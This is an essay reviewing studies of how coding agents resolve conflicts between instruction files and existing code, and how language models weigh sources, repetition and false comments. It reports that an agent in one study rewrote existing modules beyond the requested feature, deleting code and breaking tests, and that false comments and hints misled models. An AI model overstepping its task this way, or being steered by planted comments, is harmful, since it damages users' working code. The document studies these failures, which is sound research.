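The security firm Trail of Bits accepts more risk in return for fewer false alarms. Its review instructions for Rust cover code that switches off some of the compiler's safety checks. Programmers often add a comment to such code stating the condition that keeps it safe. The instructions tell the model to lower a finding's severity by one level if the condition holds, and to leave it unchanged if the comment is wrong or a mere formality. Evron points out that the model decides whether the condition holds, while the author of the code writes the comment. This is close to the stricter rule when the condition is visible in the code. Otherwise, the model can judge only whether the comment sounds plausible, and a competent deceiver will write a plausible one.

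The strict rule does less harm if the agent reports what it couldn't confirm. The agent can list the finding, quote the comment, and state that the code is safe only if the comment is true. A maintainer who knows how the server is set up may be able to check the comment in a minute. A tool that accepts the comment should still list the finding it dismissed and give the comment as the reason, so that readers have a chance to notice if the comment is false. Readers didn't have that chance with the report from the RepoAudit run that missed the vulnerability.

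## When a line is both a description and an instruction

Xu and Wu's example "Use print() for progress messages" is both a command and a record of how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. In Python, print() writes a message to the screen, while the logging library lets a team filter its messages or send them to a file. If every module now uses logging, an agent adding a module must choose between following the line and matching the other modules.

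### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a similar problem in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but they have different purposes. If the man's list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and editing the list won't fix it. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective should correct the record.

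John Searle later discussed this difference under the name *direction of fit*. A description should match the world, while someone following an instruction should make the world match it. So when a text and the world don't match, the reader can't tell which is wrong without knowing which kind of text it is.

The print line could be like either list. The team may have used print() when somebody wrote the line, then moved to logging and forgotten to update the file. In that case the line is a stale description, and the new module should use logging. Or the team may have always used logging and decided last week to change to print(), which would make the line a new instruction and the existing modules out of date. It's also possible that the rule was in force all along and contributors ignored it. The agent reads the same line and the same modules in all three cases.

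When an agent calls existing code, it has to go by what the code does, whatever anybody intended. Suppose AGENTS.md contains "Give timeouts in milliseconds", but the function that contacts the server counts in seconds. To wait a minute, the agent must pass 60, even if the team adopted milliseconds yesterday. But the old function's behaviour can't settle which unit a new function should use, so the line might still be the right instruction for new code even though it is wrong about the existing function.

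### Why agents rank the file above the code

To defend against planted commands, developers train models on an instruction hierarchy that gives system and user messages priority over tool output. This training also teaches models to favour instruction files, whether or not they are accurate, so models give a stale line in AGENTS.md priority over the current code.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority, which the model uses to resolve conflicts. The commentator Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the first version, from 2024, already told models to treat instructions inside attached files and tool outputs as information. According to Xu and Wu, the Spec gives tool output no authority of its own.

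OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The revision does put more weight on working out what people want. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions. The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes its statement that current models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

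Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should treat instructions in a document or tool result as information when deciding how to carry out the wishes of the people it works for. It also says Claude should judge how reliable such material is. For example, Claude may reasonably trust an established programming tool but should be sceptical of a low-quality website.

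A text's authority to give orders is separate from its value as evidence. A nurse takes orders from a doctor but relies on a thermometer for a patient's temperature. Similarly, a module that uses logging has no authority over the agent, but it is excellent evidence that the project uses logging. An agent that applies the hierarchy to descriptions as well as commands will wrongly discount this evidence.

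### Forty projects with a conflicting file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to see what agents do in this situation. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To add the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices between two conventions, such as print() or logging. The existing code always used one convention and the instruction file prescribed the other. Xu and Wu tested 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions. For example, some files prescribed logging where the code used print(), and others did the reverse, so an agent's general preference for logging couldn't explain the results.

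They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, twice on each project. They then repeated all the runs with one more sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. The sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. There were 320 runs in total.

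Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' 720 choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 91.4% matched the code.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
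| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict but still followed the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the modules were wrong. The main exceptions were choices about how to store amounts of money and handle configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time. Choices about money can change a program's results as well as its style, so the agent may have been more careful with them, but two kinds of choice are too few to be sure.

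Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 runs it changed the existing code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, and tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a set of named values called Column with plain strings, so the original tests could no longer import Column.

This rewrite was a mistake on either reading of the line. If the line was stale, Codex damaged working code. If it was a new instruction, the team might have wanted the old modules converted eventually, but they had asked only for a new feature and would have expected the tests to keep working.

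Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to the instruction hierarchy. The effect of the added sentence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent that preferred written rules to code examples for some other reason would also obey the sentence. Claude Code's emphatic introduction to instruction files isn't necessary for the effect, since Codex CLI has none and followed the file even more often.

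### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found that agents follow a written rule over code that contradicts it. They put ten engineering rules in STYLE.md, varied how many of them the existing code broke, and gave agents small programming tasks one at a time. In all 39 trials, the agents followed STYLE.md wherever the code conflicted with it.

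In some trials, the document called for better practices than the existing code used, so agents that followed it might simply have been writing good code. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also paired good code with a document that called for bad practices, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The agents still followed the document.

Another experiment measured how much harm a bad standard does. It compared a correct standard, no standard and a standard that required the worse form, with ten trials of each and 3,385 decisions in total.

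| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better form |
|---|---|
| A correct standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code that showed the better form | 33% |
| A stale standard that demanded the worse form | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds for files like the one they tested, which was wrong on every disputed point, but most real files are only partly wrong. If agents follow each rule separately, they would choose the better form 90% of the time with a file in which 10% of the rules are stale, compared with 33% if the team deleted the file. On these figures, deleting the whole file makes sense only if more than about two-thirds of its rules are stale. Deleting only the stale rules would be better still, but the team would have to identify them.

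How the agents received STYLE.md also matters for Xu and Wu's explanation. The tasks told agents to reread it, so its rules presumably arrived as tool output, like the code. If so, the type of message can't be the only reason agents follow written rules over the code. But the agents may have treated the document as carrying the user's authority because the task told them to read it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents were responding to the document's authority, its prose form or the order in which they read things.

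### How strongly agents follow existing code

Agents do pay attention to code when no written rule contradicts it. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,625 trials with four models. Most trials used a small web application for managing tasks and projects. Three of its files handled task requests and three handled project requests, and the agent had to add support for another kind of task request. The researchers studied six pairs of equally valid options, such as returning a task's identifier as the number 1 or the text "1", and their tests accepted either option.

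With all six files removed, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 trials. When the files were restored and all used the opposite option, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 trials. Existing code can therefore override a model's own preferences. But the request included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the result partly shows that the agents obeyed that instruction.

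Zhu and colleagues also tested four open-source projects without giving any guidance about the choice. For one kind of choice, agents followed the nearby code in all 945 working solutions that could be classified. For another, they did so in 355 of 417 (85%). Both rates are much higher than the 33% that Mohammadi and colleagues found when agents had only code to guide them. The two studies used different models and choices, and the distance between the examples and the new code may also have affected the results.

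Distance had a very large effect in the task application. Agents adopted the less usual option in 347 of 360 trials when only the three task files used it, and in 13 of 360 when only the three project files did. The agents had seen the project files. In one set of 45 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had those files in its context every time and explicitly discussed the conflict in 22, but still followed the task files.

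Even among the task files, the number of examples was a poor guide to their influence. In one test with Sonnet, a single example in the file that lists tasks led to adoption in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in the other task files led to no adoption. Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain why the listing file mattered so much.

The researchers then made all six files conflict with a new requirement and compared ways of communicating it. Without guidance, agents never met the requirement. A written rule that claimed priority over the existing code worked in 59 of 60 trials, while a code example alone worked in 38. In a separate experiment, the rule worked in all 60 trials when it was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md instead of the request. In the open-source projects, a rule in one of these files raised success from 0 of 120 trials to 117 of 120.

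Agents in this experiment followed the instruction file and ignored the code, as agents had in Xu and Wu's study. GPT-6 Sol was tested in both studies. Zhu and colleagues counted following the file as success because they had defined the rule as the new requirement, while Xu and Wu counted it as failure because they had defined the file as out of date.

### The one-sentence remedy when the rule is new

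Xu and Wu tested their sentence only where the file was outdated. Suppose instead that a team has always used print(), decides to switch to logging, and adds "Use logging for progress messages" to AGENTS.md before converting any modules. An agent given the extra sentence sees that the file and the code disagree, follows the code, and writes another module that uses print().

Xu and Wu's results show roughly how often this would happen. Xu and Wu don't describe any history or dates in their projects that an agent could have used to work out whether the file or the module was older. If every file had recorded a new decision and every module had been old, the agents would have seen the same text and presumably made the same choices. Following the file would then have been correct, so the agents would have been right 90.1% of the time without the sentence and at most 8.6% with it.

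The sentence therefore helps only if enough of the conflicts an agent meets involve stale files. This table combines the two cases, assuming every conflict is one of the two types. The ranges allow for choices that matched neither the file nor the code.

| Share of conflicts in which the file is stale | Correct choices without the sentence | Correct choices with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 82–83% |
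| 50% | 47% | 46–50% |
| 10% | 82% | 9–17% |

The break-even point is close to 50%. Nobody has measured the share for conventions in general, but it probably depends on the kind of line. A line that gives the old location of a moved file or folder is stale by definition. Import rules seem different, since Ghimire and Damian found 33 that existing code broke from the start and only four that failed later. If those 37 are typical, only about 11% of conflicts over import rules involve a rule that was once accurate, and the sentence would usually give the wrong answer. But in some of the 33 cases, most of the code may have followed the rule, so an agent told to follow existing conventions might still have complied with it.

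The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. An agent that wrongly follows old code produces a module that matches its neighbours and probably passes the tests, and the team can convert it later with the rest. This is tolerable for print() and logging, but much worse if the new rule forbids writing customers' card numbers to the log, because following the existing code would repeat the problem the team was trying to stop.

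The second half of Xu and Wu's sentence, which asks the agent to report conflicts, reduces the harm in both cases. In every run that included it, both agents reported the conflicts they found, so a reader of the reply could correct a wrong choice. Teams could keep this request and drop the rule that code always takes precedence. Without being asked, Claude Code reported nearly every conflict, but Codex CLI almost never did.

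Following existing code could also stop a gradual change from spreading. Suppose the team has converted all its project files from print() to logging but none of its task files. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that an agent working on tasks would nearly always follow the old task files. Each module it added would give the next agent another nearby example of print(). The team would need a written rule to break this pattern, but agents that followed the extra sentence would disregard that rule.

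The team could try to protect its rule by stating that the rule takes precedence over existing code, as Zhu and colleagues did. The agent would then have one instruction to follow the code and another to follow the rule. Both would be in the same user message, so the instruction hierarchy wouldn't decide between them. Neither study tested this combination.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, offers some indirect evidence. Most of the study's 1,650 Claude Code sessions included a file with an instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". The stated reason was that an audit system required it. In some sessions, a second file banned comments of this kind inside functions, but the ban had no detectable effect on how often agents added the marker. This suggests that agents can keep following a specific rule that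 comes with a reason when a more general rule contradicts it. However, Xu and Wu's sentence was also general, and it overrode many specific rules, perhaps because it dealt directly with conflicts between documents and code.

### Evidence that separates the two cases

An agent can often tell a stale description from a new instruction by checking what the code looked like when somebody wrote the line. If the modules used print() then and changed to logging later, the line is probably a stale description. If they already used logging, the line can't have been an accurate description, so it was probably an instruction.

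Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the line is a stale description or a statement of a new intention. Suppose also that 95% of stale descriptions matched the code when they were written, and that 10% of lines stating a new intention did, perhaps because somebody converted the code and another person later reversed the change. If the agent finds that the line originally matched, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the probability that the line is stale rises to about 90%. If the line didn't match, the ratio is 0.05/0.90, and the probability falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, but even if they are some way off, checking the history would be far more useful than a fixed rule favouring either reading.

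The agent should check the date of the rule itself, not just the date of the last edit to the line. It should also consider that people may have stopped following a rule the team never withdrew. The history would then show code that matched the line at first and later didn't, just as it would for a stale description. How the code changed can help distinguish the two. A single commit that converts every module to logging, with a message explaining why, looks like a decision, while a few scattered modules by different contributors that break the rule look more like neglect.

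Other clues come from the line's origin and wording. A convention that Claude Code's /init command drafted from the code is a description, even if it is worded as an instruction. A line that someone added by hand after a discussion about changing the convention is much more likely to be an instruction. Phrases such as "from now on" or "in new modules" also suggest an instruction, as does a stated reason that couldn't have been inferred from the existing code. An automatic check that rejects print() would show that the project now enforces logging, though its configuration can also be out of date.

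Grammar alone is a weak clue to whether a line is a rule or a description. Xu and Wu suggest that developers train models to distinguish rules such as "Run the tests before you commit" from descriptions such as "We use print for progress messages", and to check the descriptions against the code. This would work well for lines as clearly worded as these, but their own example of a stale line begins with "Use", so a model that sorted lines by grammar would class it as a rule.

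Modules written after the line are also weaker evidence for it than they seem. Suppose the three newest modules use print(), as the line prescribes, while the older ones use logging. This might be the start of a deliberate change, or earlier agents might have obeyed a stale line. If the agents were just obeying the line, the new modules can't corroborate it. The agent should give more weight to commits that convert an existing module, particularly if the commit message gives a reason that doesn't come from the instruction file.

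A better sentence for the user's instruction file might tell the agent to check whether the line or the code changed last, follow the most recent deliberate decision when writing new code, leave existing modules alone and report the conflict. None of these studies tested such a sentence. Following it would take the agent more work, and agents currently spend few of their actions on a project's history. Researchers could test it by giving agents two versions of a project with identical files but different histories, one in which the code had moved away from the line and one in which the line was a new decision. An agent that made the same choice in both versions would have ignored the history.

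Sometimes the history won't settle the matter, for instance when one large first commit contains both the line and the code. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 Model Spec tells models to seek clarification when they need it, and a member of the team could probably answer in a few seconds. But when nobody is there to answer, asking can mean no work gets done. In some of McMillan's unattended sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a question and wrote no code. For a choice as easy to reverse as print() or logging, the agent could pick the more likely convention, finish the module and put the question in its final reply.

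## Whether language models weigh sources by their reliability

Looking up a line's history, author and likely copies helps an agent only if the information changes what it does. Hovland and Weiss found that readers moved further towards an article's position when they trusted its source. Researchers have tested whether language models also give more weight to more reliable sources, but mostly outside programming. The experiments below on track records, news sites, impossible statistics and repetition used invented cases, factual questions and workplace messages, so applying their results to repositories is an inference. Only the experiments on comments and names concern code, and the largest of them used models from 2024 and early 2025.

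### Exchanging two track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 short fictional cases with conflicting reports. The cases come from 25 settings, one of which is software development. In one case, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt includes each observer's record on eight earlier reports. Seven of one observer's reports matched a later trusted check, compared with four of the other's, which is about what guessing would produce.

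Zhang and colleagues asked each model which observer had the better record. In a separate request, so that one answer couldn't influence the other, they asked which cabinet the evidence supported. They then exchanged the two records, left the rest of the case unchanged, and asked again. If one observer reports A and the other reports B, the effect of the exchange is:

history-swap effect = P(model chooses B, if B's observer has the better record) − P(model chooses B, if A's observer has the better record)

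A model that always sides with the source that has the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The researchers measured other influences the same way, by changing one feature of a case and counting how often the model's choice changed. This table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases.

| Model | Identified the better record | History swap (points) | Reports with separate origins, not a shared one (points) | Later event, not an earlier one (points) |
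|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 |

All six models could nearly always identify the observer with the better record, but they differed widely in how much the records affected their choices. When the observers' records were swapped, GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time and Qwen3.8-27B never did.

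Ignoring the observers' track records can sometimes be reasonable. Each case also includes a trusted record of where the binder was earlier that day. Suppose a model thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody has moved it since, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the original cabinet. If the observer who was right seven times out of eight reports that the binder is elsewhere, that report has a likelihood ratio of 7, and the other observer's report has a ratio of 1. The odds are then still 9 to 7 in favour of the original cabinet, so the model should choose it whichever observer has the better track record. Zhang and colleagues count neither choice as correct in these cases.

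Some of the other influences are harder to defend. Qwen3.5-27B, another model that almost ignored the track records, chose an answer 43.7 points less often when the report supporting it came first in the prompt. If a coding agent had a similar bias, the order in which it opened the README and the docstring would affect which one it believed.

The column on separate origins shows whether models treat two reports differently when both derive from the same original record. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to this and GPT-6 Sol hardly at all. But GPT-6 Sol did respond to shared origins in another test, where two messengers delivered two messages and the researchers changed only whether the messages came from one original record or two. This changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. A model's response to one arrangement of evidence therefore doesn't reliably predict its response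 to another.

GPT-6 Sol's perfect score on the history swap also doesn't mean it will weigh the texts in a repository well. In Codex, it followed the instruction file in nearly every conflict that Xu and Wu created, even though the working code did the opposite. Those projects contained nothing like a score of seven out of eight, and repositories rarely do.

### Telling a model how to weigh evidence

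Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a different prompt would make three Qwen models use the track records. They added one of four passages just before the question:

- irrelevant text, to check whether extra length alone had an effect
- a prose summary of the relevant facts, including the track records
- the same facts, organised as a ledger by source
- the ledger followed by a principle for weighing evidence

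Under the principle, the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports are independent, and when the events happened. It should not count repeated reports as new evidence or choose an answer based on the order of the text. The principle doesn't indicate which answer is better.

| Added passage | History swap, Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
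|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| Ledger and principle | 64.4 | 65.0 | 0.6 |

Restating facts already in the prompt clearly increased how much the two larger models used the track records, and adding the principle increased it by another 39.2 and 47.2 points. Organising the facts as a ledger had no clear effect on these models' use of the records. The smallest model still did not use the track records, but the principle increased its response to whether reports had separate origins from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

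The principle is an explicit instruction to consider past reliability, so the result partly shows that models follow instructions. Following such an instruction would still be useful in a coding agent. A harness could display any available information about a docstring's author and age beside the docstring, together with a similar principle. Nobody has tested this, and the experiment covered only three models from one family. As a side effect, the principle also reduced Qwen3.5-27B's response to the timing of events by 11.8 points, and an agent often needs timing to recognise a stale claim.

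### When the model has to know the source

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use what they already know about real news sites, rather than a record stated in the prompt. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year, then told it that a named site had given a particular figure and asked again. The figures ranged from a third of the true value to three times it. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable professional raters considered them.

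A model that weighed its sources would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, how much the models changed their answers had almost no relation to the site's reliability. The site's popularity mattered about twice as much, though its effect was also small. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures and resisting false ones, but no better at distinguishing between sources. The models included GPT-5 but none from 2026.

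Some simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the site's reliability before answering again. This fits the finding that restated facts influence models more. If the pattern extends to code, an agent might give too much weight to documentation from a famous project and too little to an obscure maintainer who is usually right.

### Impossible statistics among several sources

A reader can also judge a report by whether its contents make sense. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested, in more than a million trials, whether six models do this when sources disagree. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, supported their estimate.

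In some threads the analyst described a sound method but reported an impossible result. One message gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. The margin of error for a proportion p in a sample of n is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.7 percentage points here. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, so the analyst's is almost 60 times too narrow.

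The researchers measured the analyst's influence as:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

An influence of 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In one thread, the other sources gave about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, with a similarly impossible interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the interval as suspiciously narrow but still gave the analysis significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. Similarly, Claude Code reported conflicts with an instruction file but still followed the file.

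When the models saw only the analyst's message and were asked to review its statistics, they identified the impossible retention interval at least 95% of the time. But in the full thread, where nobody agreed with the analyst, impossible statistics still seemed to add about 74% as much influence as valid ones, compared with a message that described the method without statistics.

The 74% figure combines three subjects, and in one of them the models mostly couldn't find the flaw at all. In the marketing example, the impossible figure was a probability too small for the experiment to have produced. Models identified this in at most 23% of reviews when they saw the message alone, so they had little knowledge to apply in the full thread. For customer retention, where they did have the knowledge, some models used it. A separate analysis, averaged over all patterns of agreement, gives the analyst's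 share of the four sources' total influence:

| Model | No statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |

These three models gave the impossible interval almost no weight, but they didn't count it against the analyst. They should have, because an analyst who reports an impossible interval has either invented it or misunderstood the calculation, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the message. The gap between recognising bad evidence and discounting it is therefore real, but for the strongest models on the easiest flaw it is smaller than you would expect from the 74% figure.

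Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, then tested them on a different subject. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged about 0.87 when the message appeared alone and 0.54 when it appeared among four sources. Information about validity seems to be missing or much harder to find when the model has several sources to combine, though these classifiers could have missed a more complex signal.

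#### Prompts that lower trust in everything

Pradhan and Goley tried three prompts to get models to check the statistics. The first, a general request to evaluate all the sources critically, made little difference. The second told models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third gave them a checklist of the exact tests that would reveal the flaws. This table shows the analyst's influence, first with impossible statistics and then with valid ones.

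| Model | No extra prompt | Told to verify | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |

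All six models trusted valid statistics less when told to verify. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. The term fits Sonnet well, since its trust in valid statistics fell slightly more than its trust in impossible ones. It fits Opus less well, because nearly all of Opus's lost trust was in the impossible statistics. With the checklist, the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones grew for every model, so the models told the two apart better even when they became too suspicious overall. But a checklist like this only works for someone who already knows what the flaw will be.

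The same side effect could be harmful in a repository, where most comments are probably true. Suppose an instruction to be sceptical led an agent to dismiss half of the false comments and a quarter of the true ones. In a project with 95 true comments and 5 false ones, the agent would dismiss about 24 true comments to avoid 2 or 3 false ones.

#### Comments that sound technical

Technical-sounding comments might gain undeserved trust in the same way as the analyst's statistics, though this is an inference, because Pradhan and Goley didn't test any code. Suppose a comment beside the timeout reads "30 ms is safe: p99 latency is 4.137 ms over 3 runs". Three runs are too few to establish the p99 latency, which is the time within which 99% of requests finish. An agent might notice this when reviewing the comment alone, but still be swayed by the three decimal places when comparing it with a plainer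 comment that gives the unit as seconds.

The experiment also suggests a limit to this effect, since statistical jargon that didn't suit the task gave the analyst very little influence. To influence an agent, a misleading comment would probably have to use the right vocabulary for its subject, but whoever wrote the code could easily do that.

### Repetition

Copies of a report add no evidence to the original, but models may treat them as if they did. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied this in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read two tables that described the same invented person, building or product but differed in one detail, and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

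The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences rest only on assumptions about types of source, since an invented newspaper has no record to assess.

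Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency's table against a claim from social media and varied how the claim appeared:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| One account's table, shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two accounts, both named above one table | 6.2 |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but they still preferred the government's version when two accounts shared one table. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of people who agreed. A search for "timeout" in a repository could easily return the same sentence from a docstring, a README and a generated reference page, and an agent with this bias would become more confident in the sentence with each repetition.

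Newer models may respond differently. In Zhang and colleagues' cases, repeating one report changed the choices of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 by less than 3 points. It changed Claude Opus 4.7's by 17.3 points, and GPT-6 Sol's by 23.0 points in the opposite direction. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study also had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to sway.

#### Training a model to disregard repetition

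Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. They then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, as follows:

1. They kept an unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, and recorded its answer probabilities when each table appeared once.
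2. They showed a trainable copy, the student, the same question with one table repeated, and adjusted it to give the same probabilities as the teacher.
3. They also trained the student to match the teacher on questions without repetition, so that it wouldn't lose its existing preferences. This goal had a weight of 0.2, and the goal in step 2 had a weight of 0.8.

The researchers trained the student model on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables attributed to newspapers and private individuals. They then tested it on government and social media sources, which it had not seen in training, with a prompt to consider credibility. Repeating an unsourced table changed the model's preference for the government's version by 45.9 points before training and 9.55 points afterwards, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government over an unnamed source fell from 29.6 to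 21.5 points, about 72.5% of the original. When the rival source was a social media account, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

The student learns to keep the teacher's preferences whether or not they are justified, so this training makes a model more consistent but no better at judging sources. It could also make a model undervalue real agreement between programmers who separately tested a function and happened to describe it in the same words. The researchers trained only one model, on a task where every repetition was an exact copy, so nobody knows whether the method would help an agent that reads the same claim in different words.

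### False comments in code

*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether false comments mislead models about code. It used 1,279 questions, each with a Python function and an input, and asked models for the output. Short functions generated by a model made up 800 of the questions, and people's solutions to programming problems made up the other 479. The models couldn't run anything, so they had to work out the answer by reading.

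The researchers then altered the functions in several ways without changing what they did. In one version, they added comments that contradicted the code, such as one calling a necessary loop redundant. In another, they put similar messages in print statements. In a third, they added a plausible but false hint about the result, such as "The return value is 3". The table gives the average loss of accuracy for 17 models, in percentage points.

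| Change to the function | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| False messages in print statements | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| A false hint about the result | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant code that has no effect | 6.5 | not reported |

The irrelevant code lowered scores by 6.5 points although it contained no false statements, so clutter rather than belief may explain some of the loss from comments. But belief seems the better explanation in two of the cases that Lam and colleagues examined closely. GPT-4o traced a function that fills a dictionary and found its correct contents. It then concluded that the step that fills the dictionary has no effect, as a comment falsely claimed, although its reasoning never mentioned the comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a function's result had reached 4, but in its last step gave the final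 value as 3, the number in the false hint. Without the hint, it went through the same steps and answered 4.

Three models trained to reason at length before answering did much better against false comments, but false hints could still cause serious problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high effort, answered all 479 questions about people's solutions correctly without hints, but its score fell 28.4 points when the researchers added them. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point on the same questions, but used nearly three times as much text. On one question, QwQ-32B calculated the correct answer of −1 several times. After its reasoning turned to a hint that gave 12, it began expressing doubt and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

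Telling models to ignore false comments helped much only when they reasoned step by step. False comments lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on human-written solutions from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction raised it to 82.1%, recovering a little over half the loss. When the model answered directly, the instruction raised its accuracy by only two points.

#### Names

Models also take information from the names of functions and variables. When Lam and colleagues replaced meaningful names with placeholders, accuracy fell by 8.2 points on human-written solutions but only 2.4 points on generated functions, whose names already carried little meaning. Using names is sensible because most are informative. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) notes that descriptive names help programmers find defects faster, and that misleading cues in code can give them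 a false first impression. It concludes that neither people nor models should be expected to ignore names. A test called `test_timeout_is_milliseconds` could therefore influence an agent before it reads the assertion.

#### Results from 2026

The models in *CODECRASH* are old, and there is less evidence on prose and code from 2026, with more mixed results. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested models trained specifically to repair bugs, rather than general coding agents. Comments could improve their repairs, but comments generated from the buggy code left performance the same or slightly worse, apparently because they described the bug as intended behaviour.

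Other results suggest that models rely less on prose when they can read the code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* found that an accurate description of a readable 423-line file made no difference, but didn't test false descriptions. Thornton's planted safety comments had no significant overall effect on vulnerability detection, but *CODECRASH* tests output prediction, so Thornton's result doesn't prove that newer models would do better on its questions.

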